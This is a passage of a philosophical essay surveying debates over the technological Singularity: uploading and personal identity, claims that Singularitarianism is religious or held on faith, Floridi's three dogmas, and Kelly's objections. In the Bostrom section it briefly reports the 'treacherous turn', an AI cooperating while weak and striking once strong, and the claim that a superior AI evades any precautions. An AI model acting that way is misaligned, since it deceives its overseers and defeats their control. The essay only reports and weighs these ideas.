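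The argument assumes that a circuit can copy a neuron perfectly. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is essentially biological, and they can accept that patients would be wrong about their own experience. Chalmers also predicts that most people would stop doubting once their friends and relatives had been through the process and behaved normally. He may be right, but the patients would behave normally whether or not they were conscious, so the fact that people had stopped doubting would not be evidence that the patients were conscious.

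Being the same person is a further matter. An exact twin of Chalmers would have the same organization and the same kind of conscious states as he has, but killing Chalmers would still kill Chalmers. So a perfect copy is not automatically a continuation. He gives an argument on each side:

- **Against survival.** A machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn him into Dave.
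- **For survival.** Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single month seems enough to end one person and begin another, so the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is the very procedure that the other argument condemned.

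The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments must fail. A pessimist can say that the person survives gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages, which instant replacement lacks. An optimist can say that Dave splits in two, like an amoeba, and survives in both. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain and started an upload from a scan of it. He calls gradual replacement the safest form of uploading, is reasonably confident that the person survives it, and says he would be happy to go through it.

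Philosophers in general are no closer to agreement. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them whether a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31 per cent towards death. Of those who think that psychological continuity makes a person the same over time, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who favour biological continuity.

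### Proudfoot's objections

Kurzweil calls his own theory patternism. It holds that a person is "principally a pattern that persists in time", and that whoever has the pattern is the person. Proudfoot complains that he and Moravec never settle whether they mean the pattern of atoms, of neurons or of computations. Her main objection applies to all three. Suppose that after a woman, A, dies, engineers start two uploads of her pattern, B and C. According to patternism, A = B and A = C. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so B = C. But B may be living on the Web while C is in a robot near a distant star, having quite different experiences.

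Allowing only one copy to run at a time would avoid the difficulty, but Proudfoot replies that this is a practical answer to a logical problem. If C would have been a mere copy, then B is one too, whether or not anybody makes C. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's plan to keep many backups.

Another way out is to give up identity and say that A "survives as" both B and C. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival. Proudfoot answers that whatever survives her death in this way is not her. She makes the same point in *Heavenly Computation* (2016), a review of the philosopher Eric Steinhart's book *Digital Afterlives*. Steinhart holds that "I will live again" is true if a suitable future counterpart of me comes to life. Proudfoot asks why facts about somebody else should make a statement about my own future true.

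Proudfoot also raises a difficulty for the central idea of Apotheosis. If a person is only a pattern, changing the pattern ends the person. An upload would have to stay exactly the same or die, and endless growth would be a series of short lives. The physicist Frank Tipler allows changes as long as the new pattern is "sufficiently close" to the old. But small changes add up, so the first version can be the same person as the second, and the second the same as the third, although the first and third are not close enough. A patternist could reply that identity comes in degrees, as the truth of "he is bald" does. Proudfoot considers this the patternist's best hope, but doubts that being 70 per cent the same person is what anybody means by immortality.

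The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, replying to Proudfoot in the same volume, calls much of this nitpicking. He says that personal identity is a vague everyday notion, and that he shares hardly an atom or an opinion with the boy he was at five. He considers himself the same person because of continuity, which he thinks could survive the gradual replacement of his body with electronics but not a gap of decades between his death and a simulation of him. This seems right as a reply to the objection about growth, since children turn into very different adults and nobody calls it death. It is a weaker reply to the problem of duplicates, because in ordinary life a person never has more than one continuation.

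Kurzweil has partly adopted the same position. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he describes a copy he calls You₂ and suggests that it probably isn't really you, though he thinks you would still be you if your neurons were gradually replaced. Mind Matters (2025) objects that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly, so if only one of them preserves the person, a person cannot simply be a pattern. That is a good argument against patternism, but someone who rejects patternism can still believe that a person would survive gradual replacement.

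Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy* that it does not make sense to accept gradual replacement and refuse scan-and-copy. Weber replies in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that the preference is rational. The dispute matters to the promise of immortality because a backup started after an accident is a scan and a copy. Gradual replacement might give people more durable bodies, but anyone who accepts only that method loses the protection against accidents that made uploading attractive.

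Optimists reply that caution could be fatal too. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay in favour of preserving brains for later uploading, imagines grandchildren a century from now asking in disbelief why people who could have saved themselves refused to. But if the optimists are wrong, anyone who accepts a procedure that destroys a healthy brain dies needlessly.

### Borrowed from religion?

The novelist Cory Doctorow began *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, by admitting that he could not tell whether the Singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Kurzweil has called becoming non-biological "an essentially spiritual undertaking", and he says that a universe saturated with intelligence would wake up, which is "about as close to God as I can imagine". Floridi speaks of a "Church of Singularitarians".

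People who call belief in the Singularity a religion may mean that its ideas came from religion, that it does for believers what a religion does, or that believers hold it without adequate evidence. Critics often treat these as a single claim, though any one of them could be true without the others.

The historian David Noble gave the longest account of the religious origins in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that medieval Christians came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost in the Fall. He traced this hope of salvation from the monasteries to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. In a summary of his own work written with Robinson, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci says that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their popular science from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.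 Geraci calls the result "Apocalyptic AI". Like the ancient writers, its authors are at odds with the world as it is, expect a better one to replace it soon, and expect people to receive new bodies fit to live there.

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), prefers a comparison with Gnosticism. The Gnostics of late antiquity regarded the material world as the botched work of a lesser god, and hoped to escape it through knowledge. The comparison fits Moravec, who wrote that apart from the pattern in his head and body "the rest is mere jelly". It fits Kurzweil less well, because he looks for transcendence inside the material world and wants his uploads to have bodies.

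Proudfoot adds more specific parallels. Tipler says that St Paul's "spiritual body" is a completely accurate description of a simulated one. The medieval rabbi Maimonides taught that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and Bostrom writes of posthuman joys that humans "cannot fathom". This last likeness is also a defect, because readers cannot check, or even properly understand, a forecast of something indescribable. But in Proudfoot's account, religions say that God creates humans, while these futurists say that humans will create God. Geraci and Robinson report that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found the advocates of posthumanity at odds with most of what Christians mean by transcendence.

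None of this history shows the belief to be false. Kepler looked for order in the planets' motions partly for religious reasons, and his laws are no less accurate for it. Readers on LessWrong made the same reply to an essay by the novelist Charles Stross that traced transhumanism to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. One commenter pointed out that Fedorov's religion matters only if modern transhumanists share his mistakes. Another, who was not very sympathetic to transhumanism, called the essay guilt by association. But the history can weaken one argument for the belief. If people in a Christian culture are already disposed to find such a story plausible, the fact that many clever people find it plausible is weaker evidence that it is true.

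Yudkowsky tried to keep religion out of Singularitarianism from the beginning. His Ultratechnology principle, one of the four that define a Singularitarian, makes the Singularity "a natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He distinguished technology, such as pressing a button, from magic, such as chanting a spell. He allowed members to say they think the Singularity will set off Armageddon, ideally no more than once, provided the belief stays out of the engineering, but said that anyone who wants Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. He also excluded the idea that the Singularity is humanity's destiny, because it will happen only if people make it happen. Cannon's *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) likewise holds that the Singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views, including his own. Yudkowsky's principle excludes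 miracles but doesn't answer Geraci, because a story can follow the plot of Revelation with machines in place of the miracles.

### Comfort and terror

Proudfoot's charge is psychological and concerns what the belief does for people. She draws on terror management theory, which holds that people control their fear of death by believing in immortality and powerful protectors. She sees the Singularity as a new therapy for the same anxiety, with AI and neuroscience in place of revelation.

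Yudkowsky's writing supports her to some extent. He said that working for the Singularity let him look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye, and freed him from the guilt of living comfortably in a rich country. His later warnings of human extinction fit the theory much less well because they offer very little comfort, though a religious belief such as hell may offer little comfort too.

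John Horgan, a science journalist, has made the best-known accusation of this kind. When he debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in 2008, he saw Singularitarianism as a harmless cult of techies who were too smart to worship God and worshipped technology instead. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) no longer finds it amusing, because ChatGPT has shown that AI is changing the culture and because the billionaires who favour some version of the Singularity have influence with President Trump. He stands by his 2008 description of it as one of the "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies" that distract scientists from the world's problems.

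Horgan's evidence supports the accusation "pseudoscientific" but not the separate accusation "escapist." He says that medicine has made no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness since 2008 and that nobody has explained how brains make minds. These are fair points against Kurzweil's timetable for ending death. They are weaker against Good's prediction about machines, and Horgan admits that ChatGPT surprised him.

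People who want something to be true have reason to recheck their evidence, and outsiders may reasonably discount the confidence of people who hope to be saved. But their hope has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Proudfoot says in a footnote that her psychological explanation no more falsifies the Singularity hypothesis than it falsifies religion.

### Is it held on faith?

Lack of evidence is a more serious charge, since it bears on whether anybody ought to think the claim true. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, made it most carefully. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe something despite having little or no evidence for it. They compare the Singularity with the Resurrection because both are weighty, unseen and remote in time, and they recognize three possible grounds for believing in such an event:

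- **Rationalism** requires a valid deductive argument in which every premise is at least probable.
- **Empiricism** requires normal perception of the thing itself, perhaps with some deduction added.
- **Fideism** is what remains when every argument for the claim has at least one premise that is no likelier than its opposite.

Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so belief in one can't rest on observation. It has to rest on Chalmers's argument that human-level AI will lead to AI that surpasses humans (AI+) and then to superintelligence (AI++). Bringsjord and colleagues agree that the argument is valid, but they reject its premises, even allowing a full century for the prediction to come true. They argue that it isn't certain humans will create human-level AI, because one can suppose without contradiction that human minds process information in ways no ordinary computer can. They also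 think nobody has refuted that supposition beyond reasonable doubt.

To judge whether the premise is at least probable, they looked at the state of AI in 2012. They wrote that a sharp toddler used language far better than any machine, and that no machine could write the simple programs that teachers set in introductory courses. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". AI systems now hold long conversations in ordinary language and write working programs from a description, so the same reasoning now supports the premise. The later premises, about machines that design better machines, need separate evidence.

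They also complained that they had searched the literature and found no account of what a superhuman machine could do that humans cannot, apart from doing the same things faster. Vinge replied in the same volume that a machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster would already be superhuman in what he called a weak sense, and that this is as definite a goal as the test itself. He expected real superintelligence to involve much more, which leaves their question about the stronger kind open.

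The standard is an odd one for a forecast. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is 70 per cent likely, and each of the next two steps is 70 per cent likely if the one before it happens. This person passes as a rationalist because every premise is probable, but the chance of the whole sequence is only 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Someone else may put the chance at 20 per cent and still think the outcome worth preparing for, as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Vinge recommended this attitude, saying that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. It takes no faith, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's confidence in naming a year.

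A commenter in the LessWrong thread made the simpler objection that Bringsjord and colleagues set out to debunk arguments for the Singularity, and people who have arguments, even bad ones, are not relying on faith. That is correct in the ordinary sense of "faith", and Yudkowsky had also denied that his principles were articles of faith. But Bringsjord and colleagues use a wider definition that covers anyone whose arguments fail, and they say that being a fideist about the Singularity "in no way implies" that it won't happen.

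The charge that singularitarianism rests on faith fits its promise of survival better than its prediction of AI. Kurzweil granted in 2005 that an upload made during his lifetime would not be him, even if he then died, but wrote that his philosophy "remains based on patternism". Proudfoot quotes Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. Moravec and Tipler go further and expect future machines to resurrect everyone who has ever lived, out of curiosity or gratitude. As Proudfoot points out, they are guessing at the motives of minds that may find human attitudes primitive. The philosopher John Danaher compares people who fear such minds to sceptical theists, who hold that God's reasons are beyond us.

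Predictions with dates are different because they can fail, and several have. Bringsjord and colleagues list Good's prediction of superintelligence by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a Singularity in 2021. But setting a date doesn't make a belief scientific. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) discussed Kurzweil alongside Hal Lindsey, a popular Christian writer on prophecy, and religious forecasters of the end of the world have often moved the date. What believers give up when a date passes matters more. The early Singularitarians were ready to explain a missed date by a disaster, which would at least be easy to confirm.

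By the end of 2029, anyone will be able to check Kurzweil's forecast of AGI against the machines that exist, but this will not show whether people survive being uploaded. A perfect upload of Kurzweil would remember his life and insist that it was Kurzweil even if he had not survived.

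## What are the three dogmas, and do Singularitarians hold them?

Floridi left uploading and endless life out of his summary of Singularitarianism. He was criticizing a narrower belief, that machines will become far more intelligent than people and may take control of them. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he reduced this belief to three claims about arrival, domination and duty. He called them dogmas because he thinks people hold them on faith:

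1. Arrival: some form of artificial superintelligence is "likely to happen in the foreseeable future".
2. Domination: humanity "runs a major risk of being dominated by such superintelligence".
3. Duty: people now living have "a primary responsibility" to prevent the Singularity or, failing that, to make it harmless and good for humanity.

Floridi adds that believers never specify what the superintelligence will be like or exactly when it will come. He says they prefer a date near enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong in their lifetimes. He compares their account to a religious story in which Good fights Evil, the end is approaching, and those who act in time can be saved.

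His own disagreement is almost entirely about whether a superintelligence will arrive. He accepts that one would put people in deep trouble if it appeared, though he says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. If he is right that none is coming, nobody has to worry about domination or prepare for it.

### How the wording changed

In 2015 Floridi counted everyone who believes in "true AI" as a Singularitarian. By true AI he means machines like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or C-3PO in *Star Wars*, as opposed to Siri. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which opens with Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, he also required belief in Good's intelligence explosion. This definition is narrower, since a person can expect machines as intelligent as humans without expecting an intelligence explosion.

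The more important change came in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). Floridi kept the dogmas about domination and duty almost word for word, but now described the arrival of ultraintelligence as "likely or at least not impossible", in a future that only some believers call foreseeable. He gave no reason for the change.

Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2200 rejects the dogma of arrival as Floridi worded it in 2015 but accepts it as he worded it in 2022. In the same article, Floridi writes that, as far as anyone knows, there is no contradiction in supposing that ultraintelligence will develop, and he insists that "impossible" is a logical concept. By that standard, he also believes that ultraintelligence is at least not impossible, and so accepts the 2022 wording himself. He can hardly have meant to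 include himself, so the 2015 wording is the better statement of what he rejects.

### Two churches

Floridi describes the debate as a quarrel between two churches, the Singularitarians and the "AItheists", who hold that machine intelligence is impossible. In his reconstruction, the AItheists argue that AI is just computers, and that computers are just Turing machines, the simple abstract device with which Alan Turing defined computation. A Turing machine only manipulates symbols according to rules, without grasping what they mean, and the AItheists hold that nothing that only manipulates symbols can think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no AI, and that people can enjoy their gadgets without worrying.

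Floridi agrees with much of this. He thinks that present machines understand nothing and succeed through agency without intelligence. His main example of an AItheist is the philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* and accused him of believing in true AI. Floridi replied that he did not and that he shared many of Searle's views.

Floridi disagrees with the AItheists on two points. First, they say true AI is impossible, whereas he says it is possible but "utterly implausible". He also complains that what computers supposedly cannot do is "a conveniently movable target". Second, the AItheists conclude that computers raise no serious questions, as if they were electric typewriters. Floridi thinks computers have changed how people see themselves as deeply as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did, because people are no longer the only agents that can carry out complicated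 tasks well.

He places himself in "the boring middle", but his view that true AI will never happen is much closer to the AItheists' view that it is impossible than to the Singularitarians' position.

Floridi also quotes Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and concludes that both churches are wasting their time. This is hard to reconcile with his own repeated answer that machines do not think. The objection also doesn't apply to many Singularitarians, who do not need the question settled. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by the intellectual activities at which it surpasses people, and a machine could surpass people at those activities whether or not anyone called it thinking.

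Floridi begins by complaining that philosophers turn every continuous question into a choice between two sides, but he does the same when he divides people into two churches. Someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-ten chance of arriving this century and wants governments to fund some research on it belongs to neither.

### Irrefutable and implausible

In 2015 Floridi called Singularitarianism irrefutable, "like all views based on faith", and also "ludicrously implausible". The two charges are compatible, because we can have no reason to believe a claim even if nobody can refute it. Floridi illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot that orbits the sun unseen.

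The claim that there will be a superintelligence one day is irrefutable, because the day can always lie further ahead, but a prediction with a date can be refuted. Floridi complains that Singularitarians leave the date open, yet in 2022 he also makes fun of Kurzweil for naming 2029, a date he connects with Kurzweil's having turned eighty by then. He admires Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, who predicted in 1995 that the Internet would collapse in 1996 and promised to eat his words if it didn't. In 1997 Metcalfe put his article through a food processor and drank it. Floridi wishes that Singularitarians were as bold, but Kurzweil took the same kind of risk by naming 2029.

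In 2022 Floridi gave a different reason for the charge, that the belief is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". This criticizes the believers more than their beliefs, so it has to be checked person by person. It fits the early Singularitarians who were ready to blame a disaster if the Singularity missed its predicted date, but not Yudkowsky, who abandoned his plan for building a superintelligence when he found that it would have killed everyone.

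Floridi says he would change his mind if somebody pointed to something in "our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" that makes ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible". He gives no example of a result that would meet this standard, though it sounds low. The only test he discusses is the Turing test, and he was confident enough to bet a plate of aubergine, which he hates, that no program would pass it by July 2018. He treats passing as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, as a bad driver may still pass a driving test, so a machine's failure would count against the believers but a pass would not by itself prove intelligence.

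A colleague once told Floridi that people should take the Singularity seriously because they had wrongly thought flying impossible. Floridi answered that the same argument could be made for anything, such as immortality. He is right that the argument doesn't show that superintelligence will come, but it may show that confident denials by experts deserve less trust than they usually get. In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022), a study of how Floridi and Bostrom write about AI, Micaela Simeone quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

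Floridi's main reason for calling true AI implausible is that nobody knows how to begin building it, partly because people understand so little about the brain. That is a good reason to doubt that true AI will arrive soon, but a weaker reason to say it never will. Engineers may not need to understand the brain at all, and Floridi himself points out that chess programs beat people by quite different means. A columnist for The Next Web made a similar objection in *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016), after Floridi wrote in the *Financial Times* that computers were no existential threat.

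Floridi recognizes how much depends on the claim that superintelligence will never arrive. In 2022 he criticized experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time", because if that were true, "we should panic. Immediately." Few Singularitarians would call for panic. On this view, convincing Floridi that superintelligence was merely distant would also convince him of the duty to prepare for it.

### His answer after ChatGPT

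In 2024, interviewers asked Floridi whether generative AI had changed his view of the dogmas. He replied that belief in the Singularity had, if anything, got worse, because people had watched ChatGPT do things that some of them had thought almost impossible and concluded that the Singularity must be next. He was no more impressed by the machines themselves, and said that a chess program beats everybody but would keep playing in a burning building until it burned too.

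He added that the claims had lost all contact with science, and that their proponents offered no controlled experiments, margins of error or timeline, only the assurance that it could happen one day. He also said that the earlier Singularitarians had at least been believers, whereas the people who now spread the idea sell AI or run large laboratories. He called the newer group hypocrites, citing Elon Musk, who signed an open letter calling for a halt to AI development and soon afterwards began buying equipment for his own AI company.

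The complaint about timelines was wrong even then. Kurzweil had been naming dates for decades, and MIRI's researchers had given theirs in a 2023 poll. The complaint about margins of error was fairer in 2024 than it is now, because Chan and colleagues have since published their growth model with plausible ranges for its inputs. But those ranges are for estimates based on past research, and no experiment has yet tested whether the loop produces runaway growth.

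The point about money was not new, since Floridi had warned in 2015 against trusting people with "abundant financial reasons" to say that true AI is near. The charge of hypocrisy was new, but it fits poorly with the word "dogma". If the heads of AI companies don't believe what they say about superintelligence, they may be misleading the public, but they are not holding it on faith.

### Who holds what

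In 2015 Floridi named Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk as members of the church, and the dogmas describe them well. Gates, for example, expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to cause concern a few decades later. But none of the three was known for calling himself a Singularitarian. The dogmas fit the people who developed the belief, or who used the name, much less consistently.

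I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to arrive and knew that it might not be docile. But he wanted people to build it early, whereas the Singularitarians Floridi describes want to prevent it or make it safe.

Yudkowsky went further in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published in 2000 on the same day as his principles. He set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and said that 2005 would be better. He chose 2010 as the deadline for building the AI before nanotechnology arrived, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he said explicitly that it was not the most likely date. He wanted at least one mind beyond the human level "with enough power to prevent catastrophe", whereas the believers Floridi describes fear that a superintelligence will dominate humanity.

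Yudkowsky's practical advice was also the opposite of what Floridi describes. He wanted Singularitarians to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any rules that passed. He said the project could move to Australia or even China if American law became too inconvenient. Floridi accuses the movement of appealing to fear, but Yudkowsky regarded public panic about the future as "the single greatest danger". The safest path he could imagine was for hardly anyone outside a technology-loving minority to hear of the Singularity, though he doubted this was possible.

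Kurzweil accepts arrival more firmly than anyone else, predicting human-level machines by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He hardly accepts domination. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says that afterwards there will be no distinction between human and machine. If people become the superintelligence, it cannot conquer them from outside. In a set of questions and answers on the book, his main example of danger is a terrorist with an engineered virus. He argues against giving up dangerous technologies because that would drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to defend the public. He wants more work on defence instead, and told Congress it should fund a rapid response system against new viruses.

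Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who largely shared Kurzweil's hopes, found this inadequate. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he noted that the book's section on dangerous scenarios covers genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not AI. Kurzweil writes later that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us", but Hibbard asked which of us Kurzweil meant. He argued that the rich and powerful would improve their minds first, and that the gap between the most and least intelligent humans could grow wider than the one between people and their pets. So even if humans merged with machines, superintelligences that had once been human could still dominate everyone else.

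Kurzweil also concedes, in a passage that Hibbard quotes, that no purely technical strategy can control a hostile strong AI, because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's precautions. Bostrom would conclude from this that the problem is urgent, but Kurzweil trusts in an open market. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), he warns that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also be used to carry one out, but the danger there is still that people will misuse the AI.

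Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closest to matching Floridi's list. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) credits Kurzweil with popularizing the utopian future and Bostrom with getting people to take the threat seriously. It quotes Bostrom's warning about a school bus full of squabbling children accelerating down a mountain road. Simeone reports that Bostrom describes a machine with a big enough technological lead "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. He is more cautious about when such a machine will arrive. He thinks that AGI may come this century, but in a 2015 afterword he denied claiming that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

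Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. So he accepts arrival outright, along with the half of the duty that says to make the Singularity benign. As his title suggests, he emphasizes domination much less than Bostrom does.

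| Author | Arrival | Domination | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes, probably before 2000 | A possibility, if the machine is not docile | Build it early |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Yes in the long run, with 2010 as a target | A possibility, but nanotechnology is the greater danger | Build it as fast as possible |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Yes, by 2045 | Hardly, since people and machines merge | Keep developing, and strengthen defences |
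| Bostrom, 2014 | Perhaps this century | Yes | Yes, by making it safe |
| Altman, 2025 | Yes, and it is close | A lesser theme | Yes, by solving alignment and then sharing the benefits |

Only Bostrom comes close to holding all three dogmas as Floridi states them, and he hedges on arrival. Yudkowsky now accepts domination and duty more completely than Bostrom does, since he wants governments to prevent the Singularity. But the dogmas fit Yudkowsky only after he stopped wanting to hurry the Singularity, which was once how he defined a Singularitarian.

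The list therefore describes the school that fears superintelligence much better than the one that hopes for transcendence, although most people who chose the name belonged to the second. steven0461 and colleagues define Singularitarianism as attitudes or beliefs "favoring a technological singularity", which would exclude anyone who works to prevent one. A few people still use the label for themselves. One has it on his business card and, in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, defines Singularitarianism as a set of views about the "potential emergence" of AGI.

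This affects whom each criticism applies to. Good evidence that superintelligence is not coming would count against everyone in the table. An argument that machines will never want to dominate people would count against Bostrom but would not weaken Kurzweil's forecast, and might even support it.

### The critic as optimist

Simeone's comparison of Floridi and Bostrom suggests that Floridi's phrase about people who worship "the wrong digital gods" describes Bostrom poorly. She finds Floridi more hopeful about technology than Bostrom. Floridi regards AI as one of the many solutions that human ingenuity has devised, and wants as much good technology as possible to tackle problems such as global warming. Bostrom distrusts both the machines and their makers. He writes that human nature is flawed and too often inclined to evil, so he would rather not model a superintelligence on the human brain.

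Simeone traces this difference to the Renaissance, when some thinkers saw machines as human ingenuity working alongside nature and others saw them as the tainted products of fallen minds. She also compares it with two principles from medical ethics. Floridi mainly wants AI to do good, and Bostrom mainly wants it to do no harm.

She also contrasts the kinds of harm the two men describe. Bostrom imagines humanity losing its place as the cleverest species "over the course of an hour or two". Floridi draws attention to what the environmental writer Rob Nixon calls slow violence, harm that builds up gradually and out of sight. Simeone's own example is the language model GPT-3, which picked up prejudices from the web pages it was trained on and repeated them in its writing. Floridi considers the Singularity a distraction partly because sudden catastrophes make better stories.

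Simeone is less convincing when she says that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom, because she later reports that he argues from the steady progress of AI and the investment in it, which is evidence of a sort. The shape of a story is also a poor guide to its truth. She mentions that geologists long disagreed over whether slow processes or sudden upheavals had shaped the Earth, and they settled particular cases by examining the rocks.

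Bostrom and Floridi both want readers to think about AI without picturing film robots. Bostrom complains that "those inane Terminator pictures are taking a toll", and Floridi blames the airport bestseller. However, Floridi uses the same robots to define what Singularitarians believe in.

### Kelly's five assumptions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew up a different list in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). It covers the assumptions that must be true for superintelligence to appear at all, whereas Floridi's dogmas are mostly about what superintelligence would mean for humanity. Kelly answers each assumption with what he calls a heresy. He compares people who wait for superhuman AI to the islanders of Micronesia who saw aircraft bring goods during the Second World War and afterwards prayed for them to return.

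| What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials |
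| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder with mice below humans and machines above them. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, each better than humans at some things and worse at others, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), finds this kind of argument unconvincing and calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass human intelligence. Without a single scale, "twice as intelligent" is hard to define, but a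 machine could still be better than people at all the things that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Such a machine would be dangerous even if some animals were still better than it at particular tasks.

Kelly's second heresy was that a general-purpose system could not outperform specialized ones, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. This claim has held up poorly, since a single generative model now writes prose and code and solves mathematical problems, often better than the specialized software of 2017. His third heresy is that although any computer can in theory carry out any computation with unlimited time and memory, the material makes a difference under real limits. Thinking that closely resembles human thinking may therefore need something like living tissue. This is an objection to uploading, but not to a superintelligence that thinks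 in an unhuman way, which Kelly himself expects.

Kelly also attributes to believers views they do not hold. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it improves one level at a time, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing. Kelly thinks this is almost the opposite of an explosion. Believers also don't need intelligence to be infinite, since a limit far above the human level would leave room for everything Bostrom fears. Kelly's better question is how anyone knows the limit is not close to the human level. Chalmers had already argued that it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit, though he had no measurement of it.

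The assumption about solving most problems matters most for the hopeful school. Kelly calls it "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He says that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain enough data. Someone has to run the experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check in the real world that the omission did not matter. Kelly argues that inventing a better mind also takes data, trial and error. His argument is a strong objection to Kurzweil's timetable for curing ageing, but a weaker one to an explosion in software, because a computer can run many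 experiments on a program in the time a cell takes to divide.

The belief that superintelligence will solve most problems is also nearly the opposite of the belief that it will dominate humanity, and a takeover could happen even if the first belief is false. Kelly set out to answer people who fear a takeover, but this part of his list describes Kurzweil's views better than Bostrom's.

Kelly ends by conceding that the probability of some kind of singularity is "greater than zero", though he thinks it highly unlikely. He calls superhuman AI a remote threat worth considering, and agrees that people should build friendly AI. He would treat the threat like an asteroid strike, which justifies paying for some defence but should not govern policy on climate change or city planning. Kelly therefore accepts the dogma of arrival as Floridi worded it in 2022, and a mild form of the duty. He disagrees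 with Bostrom about how probable the danger is and how much of the world's attention it deserves.

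## Can a machine that understands nothing become superintelligent?

Floridi rejects the dogma of arrival mainly because he thinks that computers understand nothing and that nobody knows how to build one that would. Philosophers had argued long before him that computers understand nothing, and some have gone further, arguing that no computer could ever match a person. A lack of understanding counts against superintelligence only if a machine has to understand a task to outperform people at it.

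### The Chinese room

John Searle published the best-known argument in 1980 as a story. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the characters in the book by their shapes, and it tells him which characters to push back. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

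Searle thought that a computer is in the same position as this man. It handles symbols by their shape, according to rules, and can't learn from this process what they mean. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for combining symbols) but no semantics (meaning). He concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

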